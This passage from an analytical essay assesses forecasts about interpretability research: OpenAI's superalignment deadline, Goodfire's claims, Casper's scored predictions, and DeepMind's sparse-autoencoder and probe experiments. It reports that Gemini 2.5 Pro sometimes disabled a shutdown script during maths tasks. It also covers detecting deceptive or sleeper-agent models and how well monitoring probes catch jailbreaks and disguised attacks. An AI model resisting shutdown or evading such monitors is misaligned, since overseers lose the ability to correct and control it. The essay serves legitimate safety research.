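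OpenAI acknowledged in May 2023 that the method had many limitations, and that the company still had "a long way to go" before such techniques could reveal behaviours like dishonesty. It later set a four-year deadline for doing this and everything else in the plan.

### What became of the programme

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. It had announced the team less than eleven months earlier. That month, Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received the promised compute. If they are right, OpenAI broke the only part of the announcement that was clearly a promise.

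The goal could outlast the team, because Leike and Sutskever had expected many teams to contribute. But they were optimistic about what "a focused, concerted effort" could do, and OpenAI seems to have given up on that effort within a year. So if the deadline passes without a solution, it will be hard to tell whether four years of such effort would have been enough.

The interpretability research continued, and in June 2024 OpenAI published a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute, so the reconstruction was missing a great deal.

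In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* took another approach, training language models similar in design to GPT-2 but with most of the connections forced to zero. Each neuron had only a few dozen connections, instead of the thousands that make it very difficult to follow a computation from one end of an ordinary network to the other. The approach resembles the plan to train models without superposition that Anthropic's researchers had dropped, except that OpenAI limited the connections rather than the number of neurons active at once.

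This worked for simple behaviours. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes small circuits that people can understand and that still do the task when researchers disable the rest of the model. One such task is closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. OpenAI called the approach a "research bet" and thought it might lead to larger systems that people can understand. Its drawback for verifying alignment is that it explains a model that researchers built to be explained. To check a model that people actually use, a developer would have to train that model the same way and accept any loss in performance, or show that the sparse model computes things the same way as the ordinary one.

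In December 2025, Leo Gao, who worked on the GPT-4 explanations and the sparse models, defended the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks while Google DeepMind's interpretability team was turning to more practical goals. Gao argued that researchers were finding circuits that were simpler and more faithful to the network, and counted the sparse models as part of that progress.

As of December 2026, OpenAI's deadline is still seven months away. But the company doesn't act as if it has solved even the easier problem of aligning its current models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations will evaluate the alignment of its models, along with its safeguards and monitoring. One of them, the evaluation group METR, will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. With so much still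 to learn about existing models, OpenAI is very unlikely to convince the field by the deadline that it can align superintelligence.

### Eric Ho and the year 2028

Eric Ho, the founder and chief executive of Goodfire, made his prediction in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a 2025 interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. At the end, Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, asked whether people would ever confidently understand the features, circuits, patterns and weights of a neural network, and if so, in what year. Ho thought they would, though it might take a new idea of what a model's basic units of computation are. "Hold me to this," he said, "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out."

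Ho's forecast is unusually bold. Amodei, whose company had invested in Goodfire, had recently allowed five to ten years for something less complete. Ho's deadline is 31 December 2028, but it is unclear what Ho meant by "it all". The prediction that we will "fully decode" neural networks by then is Huang's wording, from her introduction to the episode. Ho did not say whether the forecast applied to the most advanced models or only to some network. Ho also set aside Huang's list in favour of units that nobody had yet identified, which left listeners with nothing specific to check in 2028. A few minutes earlier, Ho had joked about looking back in 2035 on how wrong all these predictions were.

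Ho also had a commercial interest in the answer. Asked earlier how feasible it was to understand a language model, Ho had begun with "I'm very biased", and Huang joked that 2028 would be just in time for Goodfire's next round of funding. The company later raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath. A founder in that position would find it hard to answer "never". The forecast could still be right, but Ho's commercial interest is a reason to give Goodfire's results more weight than its chief executive's confidence.

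Ho said that by 2025 Goodfire had trained sparse autoencoders on R1, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and on Evo 2, a model of DNA, where some features matched things biologists already knew about. It had also released a tool that let people paint a concept, such as a dragon, onto part of an image. Ho acknowledged that the concepts were not yet clean and that the company had not found a way to edit a model precisely without side effects. Ho also suggested measuring progress by the percentage of a network that researchers can explain by reconstructing it. This measure could reach 100% without anybody understanding the model, and Templeton and colleagues had called much the same quantity a stand-in for what they really wanted.

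Since then Goodfire has moved away from sparse autoencoders. Balsam, its chief technology officer, and McGrath, its chief scientist, said they now study the geometric shapes that concepts form in a model's activations, and they presented a proof of concept for making a model state fewer falsehoods. Lee Sharkey's group at the company takes apart a model's weights instead of its activations. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* presents this as a way around the limitations of sparse autoencoders. In May and June 2026 Goodfire published research on whether sparse autoencoders can capture geometric shapes, and on monitoring evaluation awareness using the scores a model gives to possible next tokens.

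Some of this may well prove useful for checking models. But with about two years to go, the company was still pursuing several answers to what a model is made of. Ho had said a rethink might be necessary, so this does not count directly against the forecast. It does mean most of the work of figuring it all out would have to come after the rethink, in whatever time was left.

### Were the neurons legible all along?

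Cammarata, who had by then moved from OpenAI to Goodfire, gave another answer in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The paper argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and could study most neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and hardly any neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of different sizes, the largest about 300 times the size of the smallest. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where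 a large version had several for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things instead.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion has a harmless cause, which is that neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw the neuron only after training could take this for an arbitrary mixture.

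The 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the model, the tools, the unit and the standard all changed. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing.

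If the hypothesis holds, it removes one of the worst obstacles to enumerative safety, which is that nobody could tell when a list of features was complete. Researchers know exactly how many neurons a model has. They would still have to work out what the neurons do together, and Cammarata concedes that it is an open question how much their combinations matter.

Later work suggests how large that job would be. In November 2026 Curt Tigges, also of Goodfire, and several co-authors published a technical companion to the essay. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that they kept only the most active neurons in each layer of a Qwen model for each token and set the others to zero. When they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of the network the model had selected for that token, its loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons were apparently doing little at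 any given moment. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token. An explanation of what the model is doing would have to cover all of them. Because the test measures average loss, it could also easily discard a neuron that matters only in a rare, dangerous case.

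Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons, partly because superposition there would cause too much interference. But Linsefors expects something like it in the residual stream, the shared channel through which a model's layers pass information. Anthropic trained its Sonnet dictionaries on the residual stream. So Cammarata may be right about neurons, and researchers may still need a way to untangle the information in the residual stream.

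*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes several less favourable reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

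Hilton's figure is about nine thousand times lower than Cammarata's 90%, but both could be reasonable because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons for which somebody can describe the main thing that activates them. Hilton estimates how much of a model's workings people understand, which presumably includes how those neurons produce its answers. Ho's forecast doesn't specify either standard, so in 2028 Ho could claim success by Cammarata's standard while critics claimed near-total failure by Hilton's.

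### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

OpenAI took a strong interest in this research in 2026. Its staff spent part of the summer trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. During that period, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The acquisition under discussion would have cost billions of dollars, at least four times the start-up's earlier valuation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported the same day that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata had started OpenAI's own neuron project three years earlier.

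In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. It instead became one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. Its researchers will work inside the company and analyse the internals of models to help monitor and debug training. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's interest shows that it expects the tools to be useful, which is a much weaker claim than Ho's. But the arrangement lets Goodfire try its methods on some of the most advanced models, which are the models that a forecast about figuring it all out most needs to cover.

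## Stephen Casper's ten predictions about Anthropic's 2024 results

Ho did not say what would count as figuring it all out. A year earlier, Stephen Casper had published predictions that readers could check quickly. On 5 May 2024, shortly before Anthropic released a paper on sparse autoencoders, he listed ten things it might contain and gave each a probability. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton and colleagues, reported millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

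In a twelve-post series finished in February 2023, Casper argued that engineers working on real alignment problems hardly used interpretability tools, and that researchers tended to demonstrate those tools on tasks that suited the tools. His ten predictions began with the kind of demonstration he expected and went on to practical results that would have impressed him more.

### The list

The question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* on the prediction market site Manifold reproduces Casper's wording in full. Casper judged the outcomes below himself. The last column gives the squared difference between his probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

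| | What the paper would include | Probability | Included? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People look at the inputs that activate a feature and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Researchers pick features that seem interpretable and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 3 | A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| 4 | Fine-tuning through the autoencoder that beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
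| 5 | "Passive scoping", in which a model loses abilities that the autoencoder's training data did not cover | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| 6 | Finding and manually fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| 7 | Finding and manually fixing a new flaw that was not in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| 8 | Using the autoencoder to detect anomalies without examples of them | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
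| 9 | Training the model to behave well while its features are disturbed | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| 10 | Editing arbitrary behaviours of the model | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

Casper expected the first three because other researchers had already published similar work. LoRA, in item 4, is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. Items 5 and 8 both rely on the autoencoder reconstructing unfamiliar material poorly. If a model has to run on the autoencoder's reconstructions, it might become unable to give instructions for making a bomb if the autoencoder was never trained on anything like them. Unusually bad reconstructions of some activations might also be a sign of something odd, such as a user trying to get around the model's safeguards.

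Item 7 comes closest to verifying alignment. Casper's example was a sleeper agent, a model that behaves well until a trigger appears. Researchers would have to find and fix it with an autoencoder trained without examples of the bad behaviour. He said he would be "really impressed" by this because he saw no reason to expect it. For item 10, he suggested taking a random sample of edits from an earlier paper on a different editing method, so that the researchers couldn't choose edits for which they already had a convenient feature.

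### A good forecast and a disappointing paper

Casper, who posts as scasper, scored the list in *EIS XIII* on 21 May 2024, the day the paper came out. He gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each item it included and −*p* for each item it lacked, where *p* was the probability he had given that item. The first three items added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points and the other seven subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. This total equals the three items the paper included minus the 3.74 he expected, which is the sum of his probabilities.

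Casper concluded that the paper fell short of his expectations, and later wrote that it "under-delivered and was somewhat overhyped". But −0.74 is a small shortfall. If the ten items were independent, his probabilities implied a 43% chance that the paper would include three or fewer of them. They probably weren't independent, since a team that compares its tool with rival methods once is more likely to do it again. This makes a paper with none of the last seven even more likely.

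Any one of those seven would have raised the score to +0.26, so a single disputed verdict could reverse the conclusion. The verdict on item 6 is the easiest to dispute. Templeton and colleagues had caught Sonnet falsely claiming to have forgotten a word, and had corrected it by amplifying a feature. Casper presumably counted this under item 3, which is the more natural reading because the researchers had provoked the false claim themselves and it harmed nobody. A generous judge might have counted it under item 6 as well.

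A Brier score rates the forecaster rather than the paper. It is the average of the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. Casper's squared gaps add up to 0.2226, which gives a Brier score of about 0.022. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Someone who knew that three of the ten would happen, but not which three, could have scored 0.21 by answering 30% every time.

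Casper forecast very well, better than his own probabilities implied he would. If those probabilities had been exactly right, his score would have averaged about 0.10 over many such lists. He put every item on the correct side of 50%. His disappointment is still consistent with this, because his probabilities for the seven results he thought unlikely added up to one expected success, and none occurred.

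Ten predictions about one paper are far too few to show whether events Casper calls 20% likely happen 20% of the time. The Brier score also doesn't account for how hard the questions were, and Casper wrote them himself. A forecaster who gave 100% to everything others had already done and 0% to anything harder would have scored a perfect 0 with much less thought.

### What made the items checkable

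Most of the items name a particular experiment, and several also name a competing method that it would have to beat. For item 6, that method is filtering harmful material out of the training data, and for item 8 it is a non-sparse autoencoder. The deadline was the paper's release. Casper judged his own predictions, but anyone could check the paper for a comparison with LoRA.

Anthropic's researchers had no such test for their own aims. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, could not say how they would recognise a complete list of features. Researchers can judge a contest between two methods even if nobody can define "understanding". Casper's task was also easier because he was predicting the contents of a document due within weeks, while Olah was describing what a whole field might eventually show.

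Some of the list's criteria were still unclear. In item 6, for instance, Casper mentions the comparison with data screening in his remarks about what would make the result useful, and it isn't clear whether a fix without that comparison would have counted. He dealt with this in October 2024 by publishing eight new predictions about the next big sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each prediction required the method to be competitive with suitable alternatives. He had also become more optimistic, and now gave a 60% chance to a stricter version of item 6 and 15% to a stricter version of item 7.

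A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "next paper" was a fragile criterion. If the team got good results on any one of the eight items, it would probably write a paper about just that, so the probabilities should have added up to well under 100% instead of 165%. Under Casper's formula, a paper that achieved exactly one item would score 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, almost as bad as Anthropic's −0.74, however important the achievement was. Casper defended his total but promised not to complain too much about a paper that did one thing really well. The objection applies to the May list too, since Anthropic's researchers were free to save some results for another paper.

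### Whether usefulness was a fair test

The fullest reply to Casper came from Mowshowitz (2024), in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*. Mowshowitz thought the criticism was a useful corrective for people who had become overexcited, but that it held Anthropic to "an unreasonable standard". Casper was asking whether the technique outcompeted the alternatives in practice, while Anthropic was asking whether it worked at all on a large model and what it could do. Mowshowitz accepted that item 6 came closest to something the paper should have included, but added that "at some point you need to ship".

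He also saw a practical advantage that Casper's head-to-head contests might not measure. Researchers build a dictionary of features once and can then reuse it with little extra work for many purposes, including finding things they weren't looking for. A specialised method might win each contest and still be a worse use of their effort. On item 7, Mowshowitz doubted that anybody could meet the condition, because any large collection of human text is full of deception.

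Casper insisted on usefulness because researchers can easily persuade themselves that they understand a model. They can look at the texts that activate a feature, think of a label that fits, and stop there. He wanted their methods to compete with every other way of doing the same job, without extra credit for being more interesting. In October he thought one group had just about passed such a test. It had extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players, who found them useful.

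Casper's general standard was also more favorable to basic science than his list suggests. In 2023 he accepted three kinds of evidence: correctly predicting how a model will handle interesting new inputs, controlling the model through targeted edits, and replacing it with a simpler reverse-engineered program that does the same task. The first is an ordinary scientific test that researchers could pass without beating LoRA at anything.

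Sam Marks, who works at Anthropic, later made the strongest argument against using practical contests to judge the science, while discussing Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with simple probes. He expected that even a perfect dictionary, with nothing missing and every feature understandable, might not produce substantially better probes. If so, losing the contest is little evidence about whether the features are real. Winning may not be much evidence either, as Casper remarked that items 4 and 5 wouldn't really be interpretability because researchers could achieve both without understanding anything about the model.

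Marks is right about the scientific claims, but Anthropic's researchers also justified their work by its value for safety, and Casper's test is a fair way to judge that value. A developer deciding whether to trust a model needs to know whether looking inside it catches flaws that easier checks miss. It was early to demand an answer in May 2024, since nobody had previously shown that the method worked on a commercial model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, an online guide to what it calls actionable interpretability, suggests a less demanding standard, under which research succeeds if somebody can use its findings to improve a model or decide whether to deploy it. But its checklist also includes beating standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning.

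Casper also made a harsher accusation, that the paper might be "safety-washing", meaning that Anthropic presented its work as more of an advance in safety than it was. His examples of the harm this could do included a viral thread about an earlier Anthropic paper and a venture capital firm's statement to the UK's House of Lords. Outsiders wrote both, and Mowshowitz was confident that Anthropic's safety team wanted to make real progress. But he thought the company made such exaggerations easier, and that much of the paper presented the work as favorably as possible. One of the researchers assured him that the charge of cherry-picking was false, and he pointed out that Anthropic had also published 3,000 randomly chosen features.

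### The unmet items since 2024

Mowshowitz expected most of the missing items to happen within a year. The Manifold question was similar. It asked whether at least eight of the ten would be publicly accomplished by 26 May 2025 on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Three already had been, so five of the other seven were needed. Traders at one point put the chance at 16%, and the question resolved to "no" in June 2025. Its creator presumed the target had been missed and invited anyone to argue otherwise. This doesn't quite refute Mowshowitz, because he would have been right if only four of the seven had happened.

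The gap on item 4 has narrowed. On an earlier benchmark, AxBench, sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple methods at steering a model to write about a given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was partly due to poor feature labels. They matched features in Google's Gemma 2 to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that passed their checks. They then steered the model with each feature while it answered 20 unrelated instructions, and had GPT-4o grade the answers on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The features came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, though asking the model to mention the concept still worked better.

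Casper had asked for a method that beat LoRA by training through the autoencoder, so this result falls short of item 4. It doesn't meet item 10 either, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts for which they had already found a well-matched feature, the kind of selection that Casper's random sample of edits would have prevented.

There has been progress on the first half of item 7. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in March 2025, reports on the exercise Amodei described, in which teams looked for a flaw planted in a model. Sparse autoencoder features were among the tools that helped some teams find it. But the successful teams could also search the model's training data, and finding the flaw did not remove it. Also in March 2025, Casper published another post in his series, *A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*.

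## Google DeepMind's expectations of sparse autoencoders

Casper wanted researchers to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against simpler methods of doing the same job. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on SAEs. By March 2025, the team had run such a test on its own work, and the simpler method had done better.

### From a hope to a prediction

In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. It also released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for the company's open language model Gemma 2. Nanda later explained that the team had seen SAEs as a possible route to an interpretable version of any activation, which would have made much of the field's other work far easier. This hope had no date or threshold, so nobody could have checked it as stated.

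The team made a testable prediction that, if SAEs worked, a probe limited to a few SAE features would be less likely than an ordinary probe to rely on incidental patterns in its training data. An ordinary probe can use anything in the activations that separates its training examples. For example, if a probe is trained to recognise harmful requests using data in which only the harmless requests contain question marks, it may learn that a question mark means "harmless" and misclassify harmful requests phrased as questions. If SAE features stand for the concepts a model uses, such as danger or violence, the few most relevant ones should capture what makes a request harmful and leave out incidental patterns such as punctuation.

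The team therefore predicted that such a probe would hold up better than an ordinary one on unfamiliar data. It did not expect SAEs to do better on familiar data, because ordinary probes, unlike SAEs, learn directly from labelled examples. The team gave no probability, but it specified a method to compare against and a result that would prove the prediction wrong.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

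Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the result in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to recognise harmful user requests to the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. Some prompts included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. A harmful request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked.

The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and turned others into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. To test the probes on unfamiliar data, they used another 3,850 examples from different datasets, with two jailbreaks that had not appeared in training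 and two new ways of making a request innocent, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, and it did almost perfectly on new examples of the familiar kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

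Smith and colleagues had trained their SAEs on ordinary text rather than real conversations with the model, and they considered whether this made the SAEs unsuited to the task. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. They also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, so the information lost in reconstruction mattered mainly on unfamiliar data.

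The contest was not entirely fair to SAEs. An early version of the data had a flaw involving question marks, which the researchers noticed because one SAE feature for question marks separated the two datasets so well. They corrected this before the contest, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too. The task was also too easy for the ordinary probe, which scored 0.999 and left a rival little room to do better. The team would have learned little from a tie, but the SAE probes clearly lost, which is evidence against the prediction even on an easy task.

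The failure's implications for SAEs are less clear. Smith and colleagues said they had become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should perform best in such a comparison, and Marks shared this doubt. "Harmful intent" might combine many concepts, in which case no small set of features would capture it. Alternatively, the SAEs might have learned the right concepts badly or missed some. The researchers guessed that several of these explanations applied at once.

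Later work suggests that poor learning is at least part of the problem. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations made from known features, so every concept in the test is a single feature. Ordinary probes still averaged 0.974 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) traced failures on new combinations of concepts to the dictionary, where many learned directions were substantially wrong. Working out more carefully which features were active did not help with a bad dictionary, but it recovered the concepts almost perfectly with the correct one. The flaw therefore looks fixable in principle, although the researchers describe learning good dictionaries at scale as an open problem.

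### Questions a model can't answer

Much of the other evidence on this question also involved Nanda's team. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda and Rajamanoharan, tested probes on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They also changed the test data for eight of these, for instance by translating it into another language, and ordinary probes generalised better overall than probes using sparse autoencoders.

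Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) got more mixed results in an independent study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*. They searched Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs for features that indicate whether Gemma 2 can answer a question. They selected features using passages with and without the answer to a question, then tested them on other material. One set contained equations, some with an undefined variable, and another asked the ages of people, only some of whom were famous.

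On the familiar passages, the best SAE features were right about 80% of the time and ordinary probes about 90%. Both were inconsistent on unfamiliar material. A few features matched the ordinary probe on one set of short passages, but features did badly on yes-or-no questions, and the ordinary probe did badly on the celebrities. Combining several features improved results on familiar data but did not beat the best single feature on unfamiliar data.

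The prediction fails here too, because SAE features had no consistent advantage. But ordinary probes were much less reliable than the 0.999 in Google DeepMind's experiment would suggest. Heindrich and colleagues also found that good features for the other kinds of material existed, but the usual search had not selected them. This is somewhat encouraging for SAEs, but someone checking a model for an unforeseen danger would have the same trouble choosing the right features in advance. Some other results are positive. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, steering with SAE features worked better against unfamiliar attacks than steering without them.

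### A better number for the wrong thing

Smith and colleagues called the March 2025 result disheartening. They gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority because of this result and negative results they had seen from others on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge. They also speculated that the field had invested too much in improving SAEs.

In December 2025, Nanda announced a larger change in the team's direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks and would work on problems where it could measure whether its methods helped. Nanda accepted that, strictly speaking, this meant giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but he did not think others had to stop. Richard Ngo objected that planning research this way steers researchers away from fundamental discoveries. Dan Hendrycks thought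 the field should have seen the disappointment coming.

Nanda attributed the slow progress of 2024 to measuring the wrong thing. The team had tried to reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew how much a smaller error helped, or how small it had to be before an SAE became useful. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called these measures "pretty mediocre metrics" and said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. Kantamneni and co-authors had also warned, in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that reconstruction error might be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. In the experiment on harmful requests, for example, the information missing from the reconstruction hardly affected the probe on familiar data, so a small average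 error could have hidden the loss that mattered.

The team now prefers what it calls proxy tasks. A proxy task is something researchers can try on today's models, with an objective result, that tells them about progress towards a goal they can't yet test directly. Before starting, they should ask whether success would really make them think they were closer to the goal. The harmful-request experiment was a proxy task, and its reasoning can be set out in three steps:

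1. The hope was that SAEs find the concepts a model really uses.
2. If they do, a few features should capture harmful intent without picking up accidents of the training data.
3. A probe built on those features should therefore beat an ordinary probe on jailbreaks that neither has seen.

An experiment can show that the third statement is false, even though nobody knows how to test the first directly. The second is the weak point, because if it is wrong, failure on the task is little evidence against the hope. The team met roughly this problem when it began to doubt whether a perfect SAE would win. Success can also mislead. Nanda gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark but miss a model that was deceiving people strategically.

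A proxy task can also test an explanation instead of a tool. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down, and the team investigated why. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by being told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. If so, telling it that the shutdown took priority should end the behaviour. When they did this, the model always complied. They didn't need to look at its activations, which fits the team's new rule of trying the simplest methods first.

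### What the team kept

The team still uses SAEs when it doesn't know what it is looking for. For example, nobody had thought to search for question marks, and Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would have noticed them using only ordinary probes. Nanda also credits SAEs with showing that a model internally represents whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing. But he said in the December talk that SAEs had lost to "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" for concepts that researchers can already name.

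In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". Their main advantage is low cost. A probe reads activations that the model already computes, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, while having a second model of similar size read every conversation could double that cost.

Google DeepMind has since put probes into Gemini to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a harmful request of 90 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes one ten-thousandth of the result. Training on long prompts helped but made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers instead designed a probe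 that averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so a short harmful passage can still produce a high score.

They compared this probe with older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompts. When setting each probe's sensitivity, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

| Method | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed attacks disguised by another model |
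|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1.05% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Older attention probe | 0.3% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| New probe | 0.7% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The new probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. Running Flash only on the roughly 8% of prompts where the probe's result was unclear gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

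These results are useful, but they also show that the 0.999 from March 2025 did little to establish how well a probe would work as a monitor. That figure measured how well a probe ranked prompts, while a working monitor needs a threshold and will produce some misses and false alarms. With different data and a strict threshold, a simple probe missed most known jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Nanda had warned in the interview that listeners would be more impressed by the earlier result than they should be, partly because few people had yet had a chance to attack such probes.

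The Gemini probes also check the user's request rather than the model's intentions. Recognising a request for malware doesn't show whether the model would sabotage its developers' work. Nanda is much less optimistic about detecting a model's intentions.

### Nanda's prediction about deceptive AI

In May 2025, Nanda predicted in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current lines of research would not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent AI. He was responding partly to Amodei's essay on interpretability, which had set a goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. Nanda acknowledged that he had once shared the view he was criticising, that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards and perhaps the only one.

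He had been drawn to the field by Olah's work on image models and by his own discovery that a small network trained on a type of arithmetic had learned an elegant algorithm for it. He thought then that it might be possible to understand everything important in a network, but that the attempt could well fail. In the interview, he said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal".

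Nanda gave several reasons for his pessimism besides the difficulty of proving that nothing has been missed. Models seem to have some clean structure and a long tail of messy, half-learned rules. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part but can't be sure. Researchers have no answer key to check their understanding against, and their best results come from small or outdated models. A capable AI might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. Nanda does not think other methods will do better. In the interview he compared a guarantee that a network isn't deceptive to a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you.

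He still wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect checks. Researchers could use probes that need little compute to decide when to run tests that need more, and they could use internal evidence to investigate suspicious behaviour. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it is aligned, so a tool that catches even many deceptive models would not refute his prediction.

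Refuting Nanda's prediction would take a method that almost never fails, works on superintelligent AI, and comes from research along current lines. Nanda tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He makes an exception for major breakthroughs and says he can't reason well about what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. These are reasonable limits on what anyone can foresee, but they would also let him explain away a success. He set no date, so the prediction could remain unrefuted indefinitely without being confirmed.

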